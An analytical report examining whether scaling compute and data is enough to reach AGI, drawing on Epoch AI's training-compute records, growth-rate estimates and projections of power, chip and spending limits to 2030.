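# Epoch AI's scaling trends and the claim that scale is enough to reach AGI

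## What the claim says and the ideas behind it

According to the scale claim, larger neural networks, given more computation and more kinds of data, will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its supporters think today's basic methods already contain everything essential and only need to be scaled up. Opponents argue that the current kind of model lacks something that making it bigger won't add. Much of the data in the dispute comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks how much computation developers put into their models and how capable those models are. Epoch AI does not itself claim that scale is enough.

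### Transformers, tokens and prediction error

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. It learns from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. For each training example, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the connection strengths (the weights, or parameters) to improve predictions on similar examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped write, gives the example of an image model whose early layers come to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Most leading models today are transformers. Their distinctive feature is attention, which identifies the parts of the input that matter most for interpreting the rest, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning.

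A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, and almost anything can be turned into tokens. For Gato, a model that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind released in 2022, DeepMind's researchers cut text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, turned video game button presses into whole numbers, and rounded the forces at a robot's joints to one of 1,024 levels (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022, *A Generalist Agent*). One network then received all of it in the same format. This is why advocates of scale regard sound, video and physical experience as more training data for an existing kind of model.

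Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model works through an enormous amount of data and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point. The loss is its average error on data it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". In an example with invented probabilities, the model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.40 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.10 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 2.30, and their average, 2.07, is the loss on this sentence. If more training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.20, the last term drops to 1.61 and the loss to 1.84. A loss of 2.07 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about eight equally likely tokens. The loss on real text never reaches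 zero because people do not write predictably enough.

Loss measures only how well a model predicts. A model with a low loss may or may not be able to fix a program or plan a journey, although Raschka finds it striking how well loss still tracks the performance users perceive.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A larger model needs more operations per token, and a larger dataset has more tokens, so both increase the total.

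Pretraining makes a model good at prediction, but not yet good at solving problems. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers use RL to make reasoning models, which work through a problem in many tokens before they answer. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it use that knowledge.

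AGI is the hardest of these terms to define. Here it means a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, but authors set different standards for a match. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they adapt psychologists' tests of human cognition to produce a score from 0% to 100%. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* sets a stricter standard, any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human, which presumably means a lawyer's level in law and a chemist's in chemistry. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all such definitions, partly because human cognition is itself not very general and partly because the word "cognitive" leaves out physical tasks such as walking. Leaving out physical tasks affects the scale claim, because a system could then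 qualify as AGI without being able to fold a shirt, and robots would matter mainly as a source of data about the world.

### From "general methods win" to "the game is over"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, described a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a cruder method that can use more computation overtakes theirs. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed two decades later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less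 on human knowledge and more on computation. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, Sutton argued that researchers should back methods that keep improving with more of it, namely search and learning.

The essay supports the scale claim less than its reputation suggests. Sutton mentions neither transformers nor AGI. His examples also show methods replacing one another. In speech recognition alone, statistical models displaced hand-written knowledge, and then deep networks came in. Even if he is right throughout, his argument identifies the kind of method to look for but gives no reason to stop looking for new ones.

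The further idea that the field already had a method good enough to scale came a year later. In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2.

 

GPT-3's design was old by the field's standards, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token of internet text. Yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had built it to do. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern took this as support for the idea, held by a handful of researchers for decades, that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience on a huge scale. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern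 also suspected that older network designs would have worked with enough compute, and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency.

Gwern argues that better prediction leads to intelligence by describing what a model must learn as its loss falls. He measures loss in bits per character, which is the same kind of measure as above but with base-2 logarithms and characters in place of tokens. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers it to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words brings it below 3, and at around 2 the model's sentences start to make sense. People score roughly 0.7. At low losses, large gains in understanding barely change the average. For example, a model that always matches "she" to the right name beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits. The gap between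 a fluent model and a human reader therefore consists of many rare, hard cases, such as remembering that a character has died or that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. A model that predicted these as well as people do would need something that works like understanding.

The argument describes the end result of scaling better than the stages before it. It does not specify which abilities appear at which loss. Gwern was candid about this in the essay, answering "I don't know" to the question of what a future, larger model would learn.

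In 2022, Reed and colleagues presented Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks, from captioning images to stacking blocks with a robot arm. They hypothesised that more data, compute and parameters would extend the approach towards any task of interest. A columnist at the technology site The Next Web doubted that this was a step towards AGI. Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, replied on Twitter on 14 May with the slogan "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The rest of his thread, reprinted in full in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, is more careful. He wrote that models still had to become bigger, safer, more efficient with compute and faster at producing output, with smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of data), innovative data, and both online and offline learning. Solving these problems would deliver AGI, he wrote, and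 would take research. He thought philosophy about symbols was unnecessary, because large networks could create and manipulate symbols themselves.

De Freitas gave S4, a sequence model that handles long inputs without attention, as an example of the research he wanted. Something like it would clearly have been useful for Gato, which could hold only 1,024 tokens at once. A single image could take up more than a hundred of them, and the computation attention requires grows with the square of the input's length. So the most famous declaration that only scale was left also called for an alternative to attention, the transformer's central mechanism.

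DeepMind did not build the giant version of Gato that would have tested the idea directly. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern attributes this to the success of ChatGPT, after which Google merged its two AI laboratories and had them work on a competing language model, Gemini.

### A strong version, a weak version and a denial

The strong version of the scale claim is that today's transformer and training methods will reach AGI with only more scale and more kinds of data. The weak version is that scale provides most of the progress and ordinary engineering provides the rest, through longer memory, more efficient attention, cleaner data or better RL recipes. The opposing view is that no affordable amount of scale will reach AGI, because AGI requires a new principle.

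Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known opponent of the claim that scale is enough. He called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but conceded that the name was not entirely fair, since de Freitas knew that size alone was not enough. Marcus thinks that something is deeply wrong with a system that mixes brilliance with total incomprehension, and that the builders of AGI will have to learn from how people reason, understand the physical world and acquire language. He later granted in *What game over for the latest paradigm* that bigger models had "so far" kept doing more impressive things.

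These labels differ from Gwern's. Gwern's "weak scaling hypothesis" describes DeepMind's outlook in 2020, when it expected to discover the right algorithms one by one, as if rebuilding a brain module by module, and to scale each of them. In the terms used here, that view is close to denying that scale is enough.

Hardly anyone defends the strong version exactly as stated. De Freitas's list includes more than that version does, and so does Gwern's 2020 sketch of a future system. Gwern described an agent that learns by reward and plans ahead, built around a multimodal transformer 100 times the size of GPT-3. In 2025 Gwern added a note on how that guess had turned out: "Roughly, yes." The current dispute is between the weak version and the denial, and it depends on what counts as ordinary engineering.

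Reasoning models can be read as evidence for scale or for algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives both readings. In favour of scale, many researchers had predicted that models would need a better way to spend computation while answering, RL for reasoning began to work only once the underlying models were large enough, and more RL compute then brought better results. But the change was also an algorithmic breakthrough, and such breakthroughs are hard to foresee from existing results. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that new drivers of progress have appeared every couple of years. That record supports the weak version of the claim but counts somewhat against the strong one.

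The weak version of the claim cannot be proved wrong if every successful invention is counted as engineering after the fact, so it needs a boundary between engineering and new principles. A fair one is to count an improvement as engineering if it makes prediction from data or learning from reward work better or more efficiently, and as a new principle if it adds an ability that those two methods would not produce at any achievable scale. Reasoning models count as engineering by this test. A method that let models keep learning from experience after release could count as either, depending on how it worked.

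### Four things that can grow

"Scale" has several meanings. In 2020 it mostly meant pretraining compute, which grows with a bigger network and a longer first stage of training. It can also mean the compute used for reinforcement learning, where a model makes more attempts at more tasks, or the compute used to run a finished model, which can produce more reasoning tokens or make more tries for each question. Finally, it can mean the amount or variety of data.

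According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from larger models and more data and compute in initial training, whereas gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra compute at the time of use. People who disagree about whether scaling has slowed may therefore be looking at different quantities. The costs also differ, because a developer pays for training once but pays for compute at the time of use with every question.

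The four also overlap. In RL, a model trains on its own attempts, so compute is used to produce data. The scale claim allows for growth in all four, so evidence of diminishing returns from pretraining alone counts against a narrower claim. But a defender who points to a reasoning model's high score still has to show how much of it came from added compute and how much from the new technique.

### The five premises

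Before GPT-3, Gwern doubted the argument from prediction to intelligence, and his reasons are a good guide to where it could fail. He thought that training might require more text than exists, or that the scaling curves might imply impossibly large models. A network might also keep learning surface facts without ever reaching abstraction, or abstraction might need a different architecture. A sceptical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' case into steps, starting with the claim that loss will keep falling as compute and data grow. This report's version of the argument has five premises.

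| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute and data can keep growing | Trend records; projections of chips, power, money and data | A shortage that more spending cannot relieve |
| 2. More of both keeps lowering loss | Controlled experiments; companies' internal measurements | Loss levelling off despite further growth |
| 3. This brings general capability | Capability indices; tests of missing abilities | Falling loss while whole classes of task stay out of reach |
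| 4. Audio, video and real-world data supply what text lacks | Multimodal and robot training | New kinds of data that add skill only in their own domain |
| 5. No new architecture or learning method is needed | Accounting studies, which divide past progress between scale and better methods; tests of missing abilities; expert judgement | An ability that stays absent through several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of growth |

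The premises about growth, loss and capability build on one another, so the argument fails if any of them is false. It depends less on the premise about audio, video and real-world data. If text and code turn out to carry enough information about the world, AGI in the cognitive sense could arrive with little data from cameras or robots.

Marcus attacks the premise that no new method is needed. A critic can reject this premise while granting that compute is growing steadily and loss is falling steadily. It is also the hardest premise to settle. Researchers can measure directly whether compute grew or loss fell, but only the arrival of AGI by present methods would prove that nothing was missing. Until then, evidence can only make the premise more or less likely. Expert judgement bears on all five premises, but it adds less than it may seem to, because the experts are largely looking at the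 same trends and test results as everyone else.

### Where Epoch AI stands

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models. Its *Making sense of AI* says the institute aims to provide a shared factual basis for thinking about AI that favours no agenda. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the institute's public database covers more than 3,700 models from 1950 onwards. The institute also tracks chips, data centres and spending, and runs its own tests of new models.

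Some of Epoch AI's language resembles the claim that scale is enough to reach AGI. *Trends in AI* describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", and *AI in 2030* goes further, calling compute scaling the key to progress and treating new algorithms as important mainly because they let developers use more compute. That is an interpretation as well as a measurement, and a critic could dispute it. It concerns what has driven progress so far and what will probably drive it until 2030. But *AI in 2030* also says that compute trends cannot predict when general intelligence will arrive, and that it is unclear how much more scaling that would take or whether it would require significant algorithmic advances.

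Epoch AI discloses limits to its independence. Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, and OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known mathematics test. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), the institute's director, Jaime Sevilla, called it a mistake to have disclosed OpenAI's funding only to the FrontierMath contributors who asked about it. Sevilla also wrote that the staff hold diverse opinions about AI. Some of these appear in the institute's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, whose posts express their authors' views and not necessarily those of Epoch AI as a whole.

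## How fast training compute has grown

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Supporters of the claim that scale is enough to reach AGI expect this growth to continue, and most of the case that compute and data can keep growing rests on past trends. The reliability of the fivefold figure depends on which models Epoch AI counts and how it estimates numbers that developers often don't disclose.

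### How Epoch AI builds the record

A model can enter Epoch AI's database if it is reliably documented, learns from data, and has been trained. The long-run growth rates come from a smaller set of "notable" models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, has more than a million monthly users, cost more than a million dollars to train (or more than 1% of the costliest model's training cost, if that is higher), set a record on a recognised test, or is historically important. Staff can add others at their discretion. Coverage is best for language models since 2018, with about 1,800 in the database. It has only 215 models of any kind from before 2010.

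Some developers publish their training compute. When they don't, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations. For a transformer language model that sees its data once, the count comes to roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

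The original transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, shows how accurate the shortcut is. It had 213 million parameters and trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in the tables that turn words into numbers, because looking up a word takes almost no arithmetic. Without those parameters, the formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

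If the size of a model or its dataset is secret, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed the run achieved. Utilisation is usually 30% to 50%, because chips spend much of a large run waiting for memory and for one another. OpenAI wrote that its 2020 image model, ImageGPT, took about 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for a day. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Assuming 30% utilisation, the total is 2,500 × 125 × 10¹² × 86,400 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, it would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

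For some important models, neither method can be used, and Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses those curves to estimate the compute behind a given score. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figures for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o come from this method. Using those figures to show that compute predicts test scores would be circular, and Epoch AI tells users to leave them out of such analyses.

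Every entry therefore carries a confidence label. A "confident" estimate has a 90% probability of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry because the estimate rests on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. Epoch AI also more than tripled its estimate for GPT-4.5, from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

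### Fitting a line, and choosing the models

Training compute grows exponentially, so Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date. A slope of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year means compute grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5, each year. At that rate it doubles every 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Random errors in individual estimates mostly cancel out in the fit, but a bias shared by all the recent estimates would not, and Epoch AI has to assume there isn't one.

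Epoch AI's headline estimate is that training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. The regression published with it gives 4.7, with an interval that includes both figures. For frontier language models, those among the five largest at release, Epoch AI estimates a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Its 2024 analysis of training compute gives several other rates, which differ mainly because they cover different models and dates.

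| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable, all fields | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× (headline 4.4×) | 4.3× to 5.2× |
| Ten largest at release, all fields | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8× to 4.1× |
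| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |
| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4× to 6× |

The two headline growth rates, 4.4 and 5, measure different things. The notable set goes back to 2010 and mixes very large chatbots with small models for robotics, biology and weather. In late 2023, it includes Swift, a robotics model trained with 5.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and Gemini Ultra, trained with almost a billion times as much. No trend line can pass close to both, and publication date explains only 60% of the variation in training compute. The rate for frontier language models measures growth across a handful of very large projects.

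According to Epoch AI, language models at first used far less training compute than the largest systems in other fields, such as game-playing programs. Their compute grew more than ninefold a year until they caught up around the time of GPT-3 in 2020. With no gap left to close, growth then slowed to about fivefold a year. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on the starting date, and a trend line that begins in 2017 could accurately show a rate nearly twice as high.

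A couple of outliers can also change the estimated growth rate. DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero generated their own training data by playing simulated games. In the 2024 analysis, this made their training compute so large for the time that including them cut the later growth rate from 4.2 to 3.3. The newer table lists AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a tenth of the compute for a 2016 Google translation model, so it no longer stands out, which favours the higher rate.

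The difference between growth of 4.4 and 5 times a year is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, but it compounds. Over five years, 4.4 times a year multiplies compute by about 1,650, and 5 times a year by about 3,100. The interval for frontier language models, 4 to 6 times a year, gives a range of about 1,000 to 7,800. "About fivefold a year" is a fair summary of the recent past, but a projection several years ahead could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

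### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A developer can raise training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for the largest models since 2018. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three rates multiply to 3.6, a little below the 4.2 measured directly for total compute, because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. Better utilisation of the chips may have added a little, but only 22 models had data on it.

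Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5. This source of compute growth will run out first, because a run that takes too long finishes with outdated chips and methods. If run length had stayed constant and nothing else had changed, training compute would have grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5.

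Faster chips are the only one of the three that increases computation without a matching increase in cost. Training costs have therefore grown almost as fast as compute, at 3.5 times a year according to Epoch AI. Since compute has grown 5 times a year, computation per dollar has improved about 1.4 times a year. This is close to the figure in Epoch AI's separate data on AI chips, whose performance per dollar has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023.

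Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At about $2 an hour, renting the chips for that long would cost $490 million. The run also used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the cost of such a run kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $1.7 billion after one year and $6 billion after two.

### Does the trend fit the largest models?

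Comparing the largest runs gives a check on the growth rate that needs no statistics. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4, released 2.3 years later, used about 5 × 10²⁶, a 24-fold increase, or 3.9 times a year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, a span of just over five years, training compute grew 4.2 times a year.

Both figures are below 5, partly because of the starting points. GPT-3 used about twenty times as much compute as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, released three months earlier. This was unusually large for the time, so growth measured from GPT-3 looks slower. A growth rate based on estimates for just two models is also unreliable. If the estimate of Grok 4's training compute were off by a factor of three, the rate since GPT-4 could be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.3.

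A better way to test the trend is to compare its predictions with later models. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI recommended 4 to 5 times a year as the baseline for future growth. The largest model with a compute estimate at the time was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Extending the trend from there to July 2025 gives between 4.5 × 10²⁶ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4's estimate falls inside that range. A similar prediction made in 2020 would have been much less precise. Data from before GPT-3 showed growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models, which would have put the largest model of March 2023 anywhere from 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4's estimate falls inside that range, but the range is too wide for this to be strong evidence that the trend was predictive.

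Little public information about training compute has appeared since Grok 4. In September 2026, fourteen months after its release, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run. Growth by a factor of 4 to 5 a year from Grok 4 would have put the largest run at 2 × 10²⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. The only figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a guess of about 10²⁷ by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, based on the company's overall supply of compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos's abilities, treats that guess as roughly on Epoch AI's long-run trend, but adds that no reliable estimates for recent models could be found. The published estimates can't settle whether the largest runs have fallen somewhat behind the trend or companies have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to see that the runs have kept up.

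### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

For years, training compute grew even faster across OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2 used about 100 times the compute of GPT-1, GPT-3 about 160 times that of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Another step of this size would have put GPT-5 at around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the news publication Transformer. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

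Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to changes in post-training, which is all training after pretraining, including RL. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind.

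This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says OpenAI didn't have time. RL needs many experiments, which run more slowly on a large model, and people have to build well-designed tasks for it. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster".

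Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Developers could increase post-training compute quickly while it was a small part of the total, by one estimate tenfold every four months. Once it approached the size of pretraining compute, tripling it would at least nearly double total compute. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5, but warned that a shortage of good data or RL tasks might prevent the increase.

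GPT-5 was not the only leading model of modest size. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, so their compute grew by no more than about 1.6 times a year. The fivefold trend held over the same period because it follows the largest models, which were not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was much bigger than GPT-4 but did not clearly beat its rivals. It is harder to credit the compute trend for the improvement in AI when, for a while, the best models improved with only modest growth in their total training compute. Defenders of the scale claim can correctly answer that RL compute was growing very fast inside those totals, but new methods made that compute worth buying.

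### What the record leaves out

Missing models are the most obvious weakness in the data. In 2025 Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. It could give no number for several of the most important ones, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Inferring compute from test scores fails for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much computation they do before answering. The gaps are therefore concentrated at the frontier, and which run is the largest known depends partly on what developers disclose. Even Grok 4's figure comes from public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. A secret run larger than Grok 4 would make the true growth rate higher than the measured one.

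Selection could instead bias the growth rate upward. A high training cost is now one of the ways a model can count as notable, so the set includes some recent models because they used a lot of compute. The frontier set consists of such models by definition, so it shows how fast the largest training runs have grown but reveals little about ordinary models. Its growth rate stays much the same, though, whether Epoch AI includes the top 5, 10 or 15 models.

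The totals also combine different kinds of training. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Yet Epoch AI's totals for the two models, 3.5 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶, differ by a factor of only 1.4, so the totals alone don't show the main change between them. Epoch AI records fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) separately, but it relies partly on how developers describe each phase, so a change in terminology could move compute from one column to another. If a small model is trained on synthetic data from a large one, it is also debatable whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

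Chips can do more operations per second when they store numbers with fewer digits, and developers have moved towards such formats to save time. Epoch AI counts a less precise operation the same as a more precise one, so some of the growth may come from less precise arithmetic.

The record covers only final training runs, which use a minority of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run took less. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that total compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared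 with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for serving customers, but a company with that much hardware could train a far larger model than Grok 4 if it thought the result would be worth the money.

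## Whether compute and data can keep growing

Training compute can probably keep growing at close to its recent pace until about 2029. After that, the largest runs would need a fast-rising share of the world's AI chips, and supplying enough new chips would cost more than the economy could afford unless AI made the economy grow much faster. Data is a less certain limit, because it's unclear how much developers can supplement human writing by training on video, reusing the same text and adding machine-written text.

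Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, is the most detailed projection. For each constraint, it estimates the largest training run that would be feasible in 2030 if that were the only constraint. The intervals below are meant to contain the true value with 80% probability.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 20 to 600 |
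| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120 to 400,000 |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 |

Taking all of these together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 400 times that of Grok 4. The projection assumed that compute would grow 4 times a year, which would take the largest run from Grok 4's level to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029. At 5 times a year, the largest run would reach that size in spring 2029 and 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the start of 2030. The latter figure is more than Epoch AI judged likely to be feasible in its 2024 projection, but within the range it judged possible.

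### Power

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each needed up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts (GW). In 2024 the nearly 300 data centres of Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the United States, had power connections for 5 GW.

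In a later white paper with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The top of that range is higher partly because growth in run length will probably slow, which would require developers to run more chips at once.

So far, construction has kept up. In spring 2026 the largest known site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had about 1.1 GW of capacity, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, a site would reach 5 GW in early 2028. The trend covers only about two years, but growth would have to slow a lot for no site to reach 5 GW by 2030.

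The grid may be slower to expand, because new transmission lines in the US take about ten years and new power plants recently waited five years on average for a connection. Developers can avoid some of this delay by building their own gas or solar plants, which Epoch AI says can take less than two years. It estimates that by 2030 power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips, which is expensive but not prohibitive. The US has also built this quickly before, adding 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. More spending can therefore relieve a power shortage if developers commit to it three to five years ahead.

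### Chips

An AI chip needs three scarce components: advanced logic, which does the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data; and packaging that joins the two. In 2024 Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster for every year of progress. Multiplied together, these give growth in computing power of 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. In the middle scenario, one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a single run in 2030. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one H100 provides.)

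The assumptions look sound or slightly cautious so far. Packaging was the main bottleneck in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that monthly capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, so it grew by a factor of about 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since. If sales kept growing at that rate through 2029, the world would have bought more than 800 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that the largest training run could use 26% of the total, which would be over 200 million, or twice its middle estimate.

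But growth of 2.5 times a year might not last. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in the sales data.

The shortage also moved from packaging to memory in 2025, as packaging capacity expanded. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects memory to remain scarce through 2027. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Advanced logic has been easier to get, because the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of it in 2025 and could outbid the makers of phones and computers for more. Once AI chips take most of the supply, further growth will depend on new factories.

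### Money

If training costs kept growing 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's estimated $490 million, one run would cost about $140 billion at the start of 2030. The hardware would cost more to buy, since developers use chips for years. The industry also buys chips for purposes other than training. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), total capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output.

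Even 2.5-fold growth in chip supply a year requires rising spending. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, so buyers must spend about 1.7 times as much each year as the year before. At that rate, spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to nearly $5 trillion in 2029, or roughly 4% of world output. The chip projection above therefore depends as much on whether investors will fund this spending as on whether factories can make the chips.

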